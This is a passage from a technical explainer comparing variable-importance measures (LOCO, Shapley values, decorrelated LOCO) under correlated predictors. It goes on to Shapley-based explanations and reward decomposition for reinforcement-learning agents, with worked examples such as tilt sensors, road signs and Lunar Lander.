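Here μ₋ⱼ is the best prediction without predictor j. If the engineer drops reading 1, the best remaining prediction is ρX₂, and the error rises by E[(X₁ − ρX₂)²] = 1 − ρ². Dropping reading 2 leaves the error unchanged. At ρ = 0.9 the scores are (0.19, 0), and the first score also approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1, even though the two readings together account for everything predictable about the drift.

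A score near zero is correct for an engineer who wants to know whether the robot can do without sensor 1. Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that people will read it as evidence that Y doesn't depend on X₁. They call the effect of correlation on the score "correlation distortion".

In a linear model, LOCO equals βⱼ² times the variance in Xⱼ that the other predictors can't explain. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore divide by that variance to get a normalised LOCO, which equals βⱼ² in any linear model. For the tilt readings, the normalised LOCO is (1, 0) at every ρ below 1. When ρ is 1, the formula gives 0/0, although their table for perfectly correlated predictors lists the limiting value, β².

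### Dividing the explained variance

For the Shapley version, v(S) is the variance in Y that the predictors in S can explain:

$$v(S)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_S]\bigr)$$

With no readings v is 0. Reading 1 alone explains a variance of 1, reading 2 alone explains ρ², and the two together explain 1. Reading 1 therefore contributes 1 if it enters first and 1 − ρ² if it enters second, while reading 2 contributes ρ² or nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

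$$\phi_1=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$$

*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) gives the same pair of formulas. Each contribution is the predictor's LOCO score within some submodel, so the Shapley value averages LOCO scores over all the submodels the predictor could be added to.

| Correlation ρ | LOCO, readings 1 and 2 | Shapley, readings 1 and 2 | Normalised LOCO, readings 1 and 2 |
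|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0 | 0.875, 0.125 | 1, 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.19, 0 | 0.595, 0.405 | 1, 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.02, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 | 1, 0 |

At ρ = 0.9 the useless reading gets about 0.41 of the credit. Conditional attribution produced the same kind of credit splitting for a single output.

Statisticians used this division long before machine learning took it up. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed it in 1980 as a way to split R², the proportion of variance that a regression explains. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, describes how other researchers reinvented it several times, once by way of the Shapley value. For two predictors with unit variances and any coefficients, her formula becomes

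$$\phi_1=\beta_1^2+\rho\beta_1\beta_2+\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2(\beta_2^2-\beta_1^2)$$

The middle term is half of the variance due to the correlation between the predictors. The last term moves credit from the predictor with the larger coefficient to the one with the smaller, so a predictor with a coefficient of zero can receive a positive share.

### Do Shapley values solve the correlation problem?

In *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, Williamson and Feng (2020) say that their Shapley measure and others like it "clearly address the issue of correlated features". They reason that earlier measures gave zero to each of two collinear predictors, while the Shapley value gives both the same positive score. Verdinelli and Wasserman agree that this happens but doubt that it solves the problem.

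Verdinelli and Wasserman consider d identical predictors, of which only the first has a nonzero coefficient, β. Each gets a Shapley value of β²/d, so with enough copies every predictor looks unimportant. They then give the first predictor a coefficient of zero and each of the others a coefficient of γ. The first predictor now gets a large score although its coefficient is zero. They put that score at γ²d², but this exceeds the whole explained variance, γ²(d − 1)². Splitting that variance equally gives each predictor γ²(d − 1)²/d, which is still large.

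They also question whether the Shapley axioms suit regression. Most submodels predict badly, and they see no reason why a predictor's performance in those should count. It is also not obvious that importance should add up to a total when predictors interact. A LOCO score has a direct meaning, the loss in accuracy from dropping a predictor, whereas a Shapley value of 7.2 is hard to interpret. Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Williamson and Feng found that the number of sampled submodels has to grow in proportion to the number of observations, which could mean thousands of refits.

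### The decorrelated version

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three conditions for an importance score, as an alternative to measuring the loss from dropping a predictor. The score should be zero exactly when μ doesn't depend on the predictor, it should not depend on how the predictor relates to the others, and in a linear model it should equal βⱼ². They admit that the last condition is debatable.

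Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, had already introduced a measure built on this idea. Write W for the predictor of interest and Z for all the others. Decorrelated LOCO is the value LOCO would take if W and Z were independent, with the relationship between the predictors and Y unchanged:

$$\psi_{\text{D}}(W)=\frac{1}{\operatorname{Var}(W)}\iint\bigl(\mu(w,z)-\mu_0(z)\bigr)^2p(w)\,p(z)\,dw\,dz$$

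The function μ₀(z) is the average of μ(w, z) over the overall distribution of W. The 2021 version omits the division by Var(W). The result for the tilt readings is (1, 0) whatever the correlation.

In their 2023 paper, they compared the measures in four simulated problems, each with 1,000 observations. They averaged the estimates over 100 runs and plotted them against the correlation ρ.

| Outcome (plus noise) | Dependence between predictors |
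|---|---|
| 5W | W and one of nine other predictors have correlation ρ |
| 5 cos(W) + 5 cos(Z₁) | Same as above |
| 1.5WZ₁ if Z₂ > 0, otherwise Z₃Z₄ | W and Z₁ have correlation ρ, as do Z₃ and Z₄ |
| 5W | Z₁ is 3W² plus noise |

The decorrelated estimate was the least affected by correlation. Normalised LOCO did better than the Shapley value most of the time, and in the second and third problems the Shapley value moved in the opposite direction to LOCO. In the fourth problem the decorrelated estimate was much too small, because the data lie along a narrow curve and the estimate depends on predictions far from that curve.

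The cosine problem can be solved exactly, which helps to explain these results. At ρ = 0.9 the decorrelated target is 5.0. Ordinary LOCO is 1.8, because Z₁ can supply much of what W contributes. The Shapley value is 9.0, because the two cosines reinforce each other and each predictor gets half of the larger total. Normalised LOCO, which divides by the unexplained variance, is 9.5, slightly further from the target. This division corrects the distortion in linear models but isn't guaranteed to help in others.

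The estimates also depend on the fitting method. With 21 equally correlated predictors and a linear outcome, standard random forests (averages of many decision trees) underestimated normalised LOCO, and the error grew with ρ. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore fitted a linear regression first and then a forest to the residuals in all their examples. This method is well suited to the two problems whose true outcome is 5W.

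They recommend normalised LOCO overall. They wouldn't use Shapley values in general, but they say the values may be useful in computer experiments, where the analyst controls the distribution of the inputs.

### Reweighting the submodels

Verdinelli and Wasserman do see some merit in examining submodels. Suppose that W and a subset S of the other predictors together predict Y as well as the full set does, and that W is independent of S. Then the LOCO score of W in that submodel equals the unnormalised decorrelated LOCO. An exact match is unlikely, so they suggest a modified Shapley value that gives more weight to submodels that come close:

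$$w_S\propto\frac{1}{\psi_{\text{LOCO}}(S^c)\,\rho(W,S)}$$

Sᶜ contains the predictors that the submodel leaves out, so the first factor in the denominator is the accuracy lost without them. The second factor is the canonical correlation between W and S, which is the highest correlation that W has with any weighted sum of the predictors in S.

They tested it on a linear model and on Y = 5X² + ε, with equal correlation between all predictors. In both cases, at every correlation they tried, the modified value was closer to the decorrelated target than ordinary LOCO was. Their plots omit the ordinary Shapley value, so they don't show how much the new weights improve on the old ones.

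The formula also fails to give the useless reading 2 a definite score in the tilt example. The analyst can add reading 2 to an empty model, where it explains ρ² of the variance, or to a model with reading 1, where it explains nothing more. The first submodel has no correlation to penalise and the second loses no accuracy, so the formula divides by zero in both. Depending on how the two are weighted, the score at ρ = 0.9 could be anything from 0 to 0.81. A usable version would need a rule for these cases, and its scores might no longer add up to the explained variance. Verdinelli and Wasserman offer the method only as a proof of concept and leave a full study to later work.

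### Is the decorrelated target the right standard?

Decorrelated LOCO assumes that μ(w, z) is defined even for combinations of predictors that never occur. Like marginal attribution, it breaks up the correlation and averages over the resulting pairs. Owen and Prieur give the example of predicting a sea turtle's weight from whether it is male and whether it is carrying eggs. The decorrelated score for sex would require a predicted weight for male turtles carrying eggs, which don't exist. The Shapley value requires only the variance that each set of predictors explains among real turtles, though Owen and Prieur concede that it may seem unreasonable to compare the two predictors at all.

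When two predictors are identical, the data cannot determine their decorrelated scores. For the identical tilt sensors, the models x₁, x₂ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ make the same predictions but give predictor 1 scores of 1, 0 and 121. A confidence interval for the score would be infinitely long, which Verdinelli and Wasserman think is the right answer when the predictors cannot be told apart. They object to LOCO and the Shapley value because correlation changes the quantity being estimated, not just the uncertainty about it.

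Near-identical predictors make the coefficient estimates imprecise well before that point. With 1,000 observations and noise of variance 1, the standard error of the coefficient on reading 1 is 0.07 at ρ = 0.9, 0.22 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.71 at ρ = 0.999. At ρ = 0.999, the engineer could hardly distinguish the true coefficient of 1 from zero, even knowing that the model is linear.

Without that knowledge, estimation is even harder. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) ran four multivariate simulations with 10,000 observations each, using three fitting methods. Their intervals for the general decorrelated measure contained the true value in at most 88% of runs, and in some settings they never did. A version that assumed a partly linear model with interactions did better overall but failed badly in two cases. The standard bias correction requires an estimate of the predictors' joint density, and that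 estimate is least reliable when the predictors are strongly correlated.

The target also depends on units. If the engineer converts reading 1 from radians to degrees, its coefficient falls by a factor of 57 and its normalised or decorrelated score by a factor of about 3,300. The Shapley value and ordinary LOCO don't change. Standardising every predictor first avoids the problem, as does the 2021 version of the measure.

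A defender of Shapley values could accept all of Verdinelli and Wasserman's calculations but reject their standard, which requires a score to ignore correlation and so rules out the Shapley value from the start. Owen and Prieur argue that two predictors should get equal credit if each determines the other exactly, because the outcome is then as much a function of one as of the other. On this view, the "true" coefficients of identical predictors reflect only how someone wrote the equation, and the data could not reveal them.

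Grömping also gives a causal argument for sharing credit. As with the sensors of the fixed controller, a predictor with a coefficient of zero may still affect Y by driving the other predictors, or they may drive it. The same regression fits both accounts, and Grömping regards sharing credit as a precaution for when the true account is unknown. That is sensible, but there is less reason for it in the drift example, where an engineer can inspect the wiring.

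### Methods that give the useless predictor zero

Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition still averages over orders but lets the data determine the weights, so a predictor with a coefficient of zero gets a share of zero. For the tilt readings it gives (1, 0), and the shares still add up to the explained variance. In Grömping's simulations, with four predictors and 500 runs per setting, its estimates were distinctly more variable than those from equal weighting when the correlations were positive. Its shares also continue to depend on the coefficients as predictors approach perfect correlation, when the data can barely determine those coefficients.

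*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) extends the idea to nonlinear models. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends calculating both measures, and notes that researchers in that field already called giving credit to an unused input "Shapley's joke".

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a reply is *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025), which argues that LOCO suits someone choosing which predictors to keep, while someone interpreting a model may want to know which predictors carry the signal, even if several carry the same one. For that second purpose, correlated predictors can legitimately share credit.

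Their method converts the predictors into independent hidden variables, scores those, and divides each score among the predictors according to how strongly each predictor varies with that hidden variable. At ρ = 0.9, the two hidden variables behind the tilt readings score 0.718 and 0.282. Reading 1 receives 0.718 of the first score and 0.282 of the second, for a total of 0.595, and reading 2 receives the remaining 0.405. These are exactly the Shapley values, as is always the case for two normally distributed predictors in a linear model. The 2023 paper would call reading 2's share distortion, but this method is designed to produce it.

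The new method is also ambiguous because, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, its results depend on the chosen transformation. For identical predictors, they choose hidden variables that give each tilt reading a score of 1, whereas the scores above approach 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. They also warn against taking a high score to mean that a predictor is indispensable.

Other recent work tries to fix LOCO or the training procedure. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reweights the training data so that the predictor under study is no longer correlated with the rest. It does this at each split of a random forest, or before each small batch in neural-network training. Reweighting can give rare combinations of predictor values more influence, but it can't add combinations that are missing from the data.

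*Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) fits models to random subsets of the predictors and limits how often any one predictor appears. A useful predictor can then stand out even if it has a perfect copy, because the copy is sometimes absent. But a useless predictor can also pick up a weak signal when the useful one is absent, just as reading 2 does in the Shapley average. The method gradually samples stronger predictors more often, which could help remove the useless ones, but there is still no full theory for correlated predictors.

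A simpler option is to drop correlated predictors together. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one predictor and adding its closest correlates to the group one at a time, recording LOCO at each step. *iLOCO* (2025) compares the loss from dropping a pair with the losses from dropping each member alone. For the tilt readings at ρ = 0.9, the separate losses are 0.19 and 0 and the joint loss is 1, which gives a score of 0.19 + 0 − 1 = −0.81. A strongly negative score suggests that the readings can substitute for each other. An engineer who saw it would know not to remove both sensors just because each had a low LOCO on its own, though the score doesn't identify which reading has the nonzero coefficient.

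## State features of a reinforcement-learning agent

Unlike a regression, a robot's controller partly creates its own data, because each torque changes the tilt and joint angles that the sensors measure next. The robot also acts many times in a run, so a Shapley attribution can divide any of several totals among the state features: the probability of one action, the return that follows it, or a forecast of that return.

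In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) worked out what Shapley values mean in reinforcement learning and called their framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). Its players are state features, the individual numbers that make up what the agent observes. Other researchers had already run the SHAP software on policies for drones and traffic lights, or on an agent's value function (the expected return from each state), but had not examined what the scores meant. An extended version, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), defines separate games for explaining an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions.

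### Three games with the same players

Here s is the current state, S is the coalition of features whose values the agent knows, and s_S is those values. SVERL mainly uses conditional attribution, which replaces the unknown features by averaging over states s′ that match the known values. Each s′ is weighted in proportion to the time the agent spends there, as given by the steady-state distribution of its policy π.

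The behaviour game divides the probability of an action a:

$$v(S)=\pi_S(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(a\mid s')\mid s'_S=s_S\bigr]$$

For a continuous action such as a torque, the policy's mean action replaces the probability. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that use only the features in S, π_S comes closest to the original action probabilities in mean squared error. They also considered training a new policy for each set of features, but training may not converge when the agent observes only part of the state. Even if training converges, the new policy solves a different problem and may act very differently from the original.

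The outcome game divides the return that the agent achieves:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[G\mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{follow } \pi_S \text{ in } s \text{ and } \pi \text{ elsewhere}\bigr]$$

The agent lacks information only when it is in state s, so the scores measure what the features of that one state are worth.

The prediction game divides a forecast V̂ of the return:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat V(s')\mid s'_S=s_S\bigr]$$

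Here only the forecaster lacks information. The agent still sees everything and acts as before.

The 2025 paper illustrates the three games with a driverless car that passes two road signs. The first sign shows a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the second shows a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. The car follows both arrows and arrives. The reward is −1 for each action and 10 for arriving. A left turn at the first sign would lead to an equally short route, but a right turn at the second would take the car off the map and end the run. Each cell gives the scores for direction and distance, in that order.

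| Sign | Probability of the turn taken | Return achieved | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The two features always get equal scores because each can be inferred from the other. At the first sign, full information raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1 but adds nothing to the return, which is 8 whichever way the car turns. At the second sign, a car with no information would leave the map half the time and earn (9 − 1)/2 = 4 on average instead of 9, so the features share the difference of 5. The average prediction over the two signs is 8.5, which the first sign lowers to 8 and the second raises to 9.

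### Why a value function does not explain performance

In 2023 Beechey and colleagues claimed that applying Shapley values to a value function gives explanations unrelated to the agent's performance or behaviour. They supported this with two small examples.

In the first example, an agent moves on a grid with two rows of two squares and the goal beyond the top row. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 10, so the return is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top. When the agent is in a bottom square, the expected return from going north is 8.5 if neither coordinate is known. Learning y lowers it to 8, whether or not x is already known, so y gets a score of −0.5 and x gets 0. But north is the best action everywhere, so an agent that couldn't see either coordinate would still go north and earn 8, and the outcome game gives both coordinates a score of 0.

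In tic-tac-toe, an optimal agent always draws against an opponent who never makes a mistake, so the value function is 0 in every position and attributing it gives every square a score of zero. In the position that Beechey and colleagues chose, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square. The outcome game gives the two marked squares the highest scores, because an agent that couldn't see those marks might fail to block and lose.

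Shapley values computed from a value function can therefore credit a feature that doesn't affect performance and miss one that does. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that few real problems have a constant policy or a constant value function. They also compared the two methods in every state of a randomly built 80-state grid, and the scores still differed persistently.

The claim of no relation is too strong, though, because an observer can tell from the y coordinate how much return is left to earn. The 2025 paper accepts this as an explanation of predictions. But the score doesn't measure how much performance the agent would lose without the feature.

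A feature's effect on action probabilities doesn't measure its effect on performance. In one state of a grid, x raises the probability of the best action more than y does, but the two contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst action more likely. Knowing a feature can also reduce performance. In a simulated taxi that has yet to collect its passenger, the destination gets a negative outcome score, because a driver who knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting is more likely to set off for the destination too early.

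The taxi example also shows how easily people can explain a score after the fact. Beechey and colleagues report in their 2025 paper that they had accidentally swapped the scores for the taxi's x and y coordinates in the earlier one. They had given a plausible reason for the swapped scores by looking at only some of the coalitions. They now stress that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms, and that analysts should test any explanation based on them.

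Ranking features for the whole policy requires choosing how to combine their scores across states. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour scores for any given action average to exactly zero over the states the agent visits. For turning right, for example, direction scores 0.25 at the first road sign and −0.25 at the second. Prediction scores also average to zero. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but discards the sign. Outcome scores need not cancel, but Beechey and colleagues are unsure how useful the average of these scores is. In their 2023 paper, they measure each feature's overall effect on performance by hiding features in every state at once. In one grid, this gave 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

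### Correlations that the agent creates

A four-legged robot moves diagonally opposite legs together when it trots, and legs on the same side together when it paces. The contact sensors on its front-left and back-right feet therefore tend to agree in a trot and disagree in a pace, so the correlation between their readings changes sign with the gait. Conditional attribution uses these correlations to fill in missing features, so a feature's score depends on which states the agent visits under the policy as well as on how the policy uses the feature.

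A small example separates the two influences. Suppose the state has two binary features, x and y, and the agent goes right if and only if x is 1, regardless of y. It visits only the states (0,0) and (1,1), equally often. The coalition values for going right in state (1,1) are as follows.

| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1/2 | 1 |
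| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under conditional attribution, either feature raises the probability by 1/2 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so x and y get 1/4 each. Under marginal attribution, x adds 1/2 in both orders and y never adds anything, so x gets 1/2 and y gets 0. The same disagreement arises for the fixed controller with two tilt sensors, and the road-sign scores of 0.25 come from the same calculation.

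Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional attribution, partly because it avoids querying the policy in impossible states. They also argue that guaranteeing zero credit for unused features matters little in practice, since a neural network usually makes some use of every input. This second argument is weaker, because a feature with a tiny effect on the network can still get half of the credit if it is correlated with an important one.

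Now suppose the agent starts to visit (1,0) as well. This could happen because runs begin in new places, or because the agent now chooses differently among its other actions. Its rule for going right is the same as before. For this rule, the conditional scores in any state are

$$\phi_x=x-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]+\mathbb{E}[x]\bigr),\qquad \phi_y=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]-\mathbb{E}[x]\bigr)$$

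Both expectations depend on how often the agent visits each state. The table gives the scores for x and y, in that order.

| Share of visits | Conditional, at (1,1) | Conditional, at (0,0) | Marginal, at (1,1) | Marginal, at (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) 1/2, (1,1) 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/4, −1/4 | 1/2, 0 | −1/2, 0 |
| (0,0) 1/3, (1,1) 1/3, (1,0) 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 | −7/12, −1/12 | 1/3, 0 | −2/3, 0 |
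| (0,0) 1/2, (1,1) 1/4, (1,0) 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | −5/12, −1/12 | 1/2, 0 | −1/2, 0 |
| All four states, 1/4 each | 1/2, 0 | −1/2, 0 | 1/2, 0 | −1/2, 0 |

If the agent visits the three states equally often, the conditional scores at (1,1) fall from 1/4 to 1/6 each. The agent then goes right two-thirds of the time, so its action at (1,1) differs less from the average. The marginal score for x falls for the same reason. The two conditional scores at (1,1) stay equal because y = 1 still guarantees that x = 1.

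At (0,0), the split between x and y changes because y = 0 no longer determines x. The third row of the table isolates this effect by holding the average probability of going right at 1/2. The marginal scores are then the same as before the agent visited (1,0), but the conditional scores at (0,0) change from (−1/4, −1/4) to (−5/12, −1/12). If the agent visits all four states equally often, x and y are uncorrelated and the two methods give the same scores.

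An analyst comparing two policies, or two stages of training, could therefore mistake a change in where the agent goes for a change in how it uses its sensors. Calculating both sets of scores over the same states would help distinguish these changes, although some of those states might only ever be reached by one of the policies.

Redundant information also affects scores in larger problems. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent to play Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board with two hidden mines. In one position, many squares helped to locate the first mine, but only one revealed exactly where the second was. That square got the highest score for both behaviour and outcome, probably in part because the squares that locate the first mine split the credit among themselves. A low score for one of those squares therefore doesn't mean that the agent could do without the whole group.

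### FastSVERL and the cost of exact scores

The Minesweeper agent has 16 features and about 175,000 states. This is near the limit for exact calculation, because each of the 65,536 coalition values is an average over the states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents FastSVERL, a method that trains neural networks to estimate the scores instead.

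For behaviour, one network learns the coalition values. It receives a state in which a special marker replaces every feature outside S, and it is trained to predict the policy's action probability in the full state. Several states can look identical once features are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean of their action probabilities, which equals v(S).

Another network, the Shapley model, takes a state and an action and outputs a score φ̂ᵢ for each feature. Its training loss is

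$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a,S}\Bigl[\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

FastSVERL samples states from those the agent visits, actions uniformly, and coalitions with the same weights as Kernel SHAP. If the scores don't add up to the required total, FastSVERL divides the difference equally among the features. Beechey and Şimşek prove that, after this correction, the scores with the lowest possible loss are the exact Shapley values, provided the network is flexible enough and the coalition values are exact.

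Outcome scores are harder to learn because each pairing of a state to explain with a coalition defines a slightly different policy with its own return. FastSVERL trains a single value network for all these policies, with the state being explained and the coalition as extra inputs.

The accuracy test used a version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, small enough for exact calculation, with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour coalition values, the outcome coalition values and the outcome Shapley values. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would matter for scores as small as the 0.25 in the road-sign example. The Shapley model was less accurate when trained on estimated coalition values than on exact ones.

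The number of training updates grew roughly as a power of the number of states, but hardly changed with the number of features when the number of states was fixed. In the largest version of Mastermind, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, the coalition network took about 1.2 million updates and the Shapley model about 0.7 million. The exact method would need about 69 billion coalition values for each score in that version. A version with 24 features took nearly the same number of updates. Exact scores weren't available for these large games, so the low training losses show only that the networks fitted their targets. As Beechey and Şimşek point out, the Shapley model can fit its targets well even if the estimated coalition values are wrong.

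Beechey and Şimşek also tried training without the coalition network. At each update, they drew one visited state that matched the known features and used its action probability in place of v(S). The noise from sampling a single state averages out during training. In the small version of Mastermind, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as using exact coalition values. This would be harder with the walking robot, because its continuous readings almost never repeat exactly. Beechey and Şimşek name the steady-state distribution of continuous states as a key challenge for their approach.

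### Old data and changing policies

An agent that cannot collect new data must learn its explanations from states that earlier policies visited. FastSVERL weights each recorded state and action by π(a|s)/π_old(a|s), the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. In the small version of Mastermind, the weighting gave a lower error than the same data without weights, but a higher error than new data from the current policy.

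The weights may not correct the state frequencies as intended. In any given state, the ratio averages to 1 over the old policy's actions, as long as the old policy could have taken every action that the current one takes:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}=1$$

So on average, each state counts as much as it did before the weighting. A full correction would compare how often the two policies visit each state, but it still couldn't recover a state missing from the data, such as (1,0) in the earlier example if only the new policy visits it.

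Beechey and Şimşek also trained the explanation networks alongside an agent whose policy was still changing. With one or two explanation updates per policy update, the error in the prediction scores rose sharply while the agent's return was improving fastest, but with ten or fifty it stayed relatively low. Explanations made during training are therefore least reliable when the policy is changing most, unless the analyst uses enough computation to update the explanation networks more often.

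### Simplified policies from SILVER and ReShap

Attributions for single decisions don't describe the policy compactly. SILVER, a method by Li, Siddique and Cao, uses the attributions to build a simpler policy that people can read. It finds states near the boundary between one action and another and fits a linear rule to them. Qian and Zhao (2026) write in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* that the original method works only for tasks with two actions and a few well-defined features, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

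Qian and Zhao extended the method to two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man with 9 actions and Road Runner with 18. A network first reduces the screen to 16 features. The method then collects each state's attributions into a vector and sorts the vectors into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds the recorded vector closest to equidistant from their centres, looks up the corresponding state, and gets the action the original policy would take there. The simplified policy learns only from these examples, 36 for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for Road Runner.

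Decision trees generally did best. One slightly outscored the original Road Runner agent, although it chose the same action in only 54.7% of states. A logistic regression for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with the original agent in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. The clustering step doesn't use the actions, which is a weakness because a cluster may not correspond to a single action. With conditional attributions, the clusters could also shift when the agent visits different states, even if its decision in each state stays the same.

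In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted the simplified policy to every state and action recorded in 1,000 runs of the original policy, instead of searching for boundary states. They tested this method on agents trained with three common algorithms, PPO, DQN and A2C. The table gives the return of each simplified policy as a percentage of the original's.

| Game and original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
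|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

The table omits the A2C agents for the two Atari games because they repeated a single action, which any model can copy. Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds it, which treats action 7 as halfway between actions 6 and 8. Agreement with the original agent was again a poor predictor of return. For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree matched 78.0% of the original's actions and the logistic regression 73.0%, but the logistic regression's return was over four times as high.

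The best trees perform well but may not be easy to read. The returns come from the full trees, whereas the published diagrams show only the top three levels. The 16 Atari features have no names, so a rule such as "if feature 13 is at most 0.81" means little to a person.

These returns don't test the attributions either, since ReShap fits its simplified policies without them and uses the scores only as commentary. The scores may not be conditional. Qian and colleagues give the conditional formula, but their algorithm calls SHAP, and Beechey and colleagues noted in 2023 that the SHAP package implements only marginal approximations. The difference could matter in Lunar Lander, where vertical velocity ranked first for all three agents. An agent that slows as it nears the ground makes velocity and altitude correlated, so conditional attribution could divide the credit between them differently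 than marginal attribution would.

### What feature scores leave out about the reward

The behaviour game uses only the policy and the states it visits. If two different rewards lead to the same policy, the feature scores are the same for both, so they cannot show which reward term produced the behaviour.

Outcome scores use the reward, but they may not reveal the influence of a particular term either. Suppose the driverless car had trained without the penalty of 1 per action, so its only reward was 10 on arrival. The same two turns would be optimal, and the behaviour scores would still be 0.25 each. At the second sign, the return would be 10 with full information and 5 with none, so direction and distance would again get outcome scores of 2.5 each. At the first sign, they would again get zero. The penalty cancels because the car takes one action at each sign whichever way it turns, and both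 routes from the first sign are equally long.

Only the prediction scores would change, from −0.25 and 0.25 to zero, because the expected return would be 10 at both signs. But the car drives the same route with or without the cost, so this change doesn't measure the term's influence on its behaviour. If the walking robot learns to crouch, feature scores might show that it crouches in response to its tilt sensor. To find out whether the speed term or the stability term led it to crouch, the analyst has to make the reward terms the players.

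## Reward terms of an agent that is already trained

When a reward is a sum of terms, an agent's forecast of future reward can be split in the same way. Many agents learn a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Reward decomposition learns one Q-value for each reward term. If the reward is a weighted sum with weights wᵢ, then

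$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

where Qᵢ is the expected return from term i alone. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove this from the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The equation therefore holds however strongly the terms are correlated. Every Qᵢ refers to the same policy π, which the agent learned from the full reward.

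Researchers had already split Q-values by reward term, mainly to speed up learning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) used the split to explain an agent's decisions, and found that an existing method, HRA, was unsuitable for this. HRA trained each term's Q-value as if the agent would go on to maximise that term alone. In a grid world with gold and treasure, an HRA agent next to the treasure kept walking into a wall until the run ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the run, and the Q-value for gold included the reward for fetching some gold next, which the agent never did.

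Juozapaitis and colleagues instead updated every Q-value by assuming that the agent would next take the action with the highest total Q-value. They proved that the separate Q-values converge to those of the optimal policy when the agent stores them in a table.

### Comparing two actions

Suppose a simulated moon lander can fire its main engine or do nothing. Compared with doing nothing, firing the engine changes the weighted Q-values by +1 for landing, +4 for crash avoidance and −3 for fuel. The total is +2, so the agent fires. Juozapaitis and colleagues call such a list of differences a reward difference explanation.

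A long list of terms is hard to read, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here, crash avoidance is enough, since 4 is more than 3. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every member of the positive set necessary. To find it, the analyst removes the smallest advantage from the positive set and looks for disadvantages that outweigh the advantages left in it. Removing crash avoidance leaves an advantage of 0, which the disadvantage in fuel outweighs. The explanation is therefore crash avoidance against fuel, with landing omitted.

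Juozapaitis and colleagues applied this to Lunar Lander, a standard test problem whose reward includes shaping terms, which are extra rewards that guide learning. Here they reward approaching the pad, slowing down, staying upright and touching the ground with the legs. The shaping terms almost entirely governed the decisions of the agents that learned to land. Near the pad, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to matter most, the explanation for firing the engine consisted mainly of the terms for velocity and distance to the pad.

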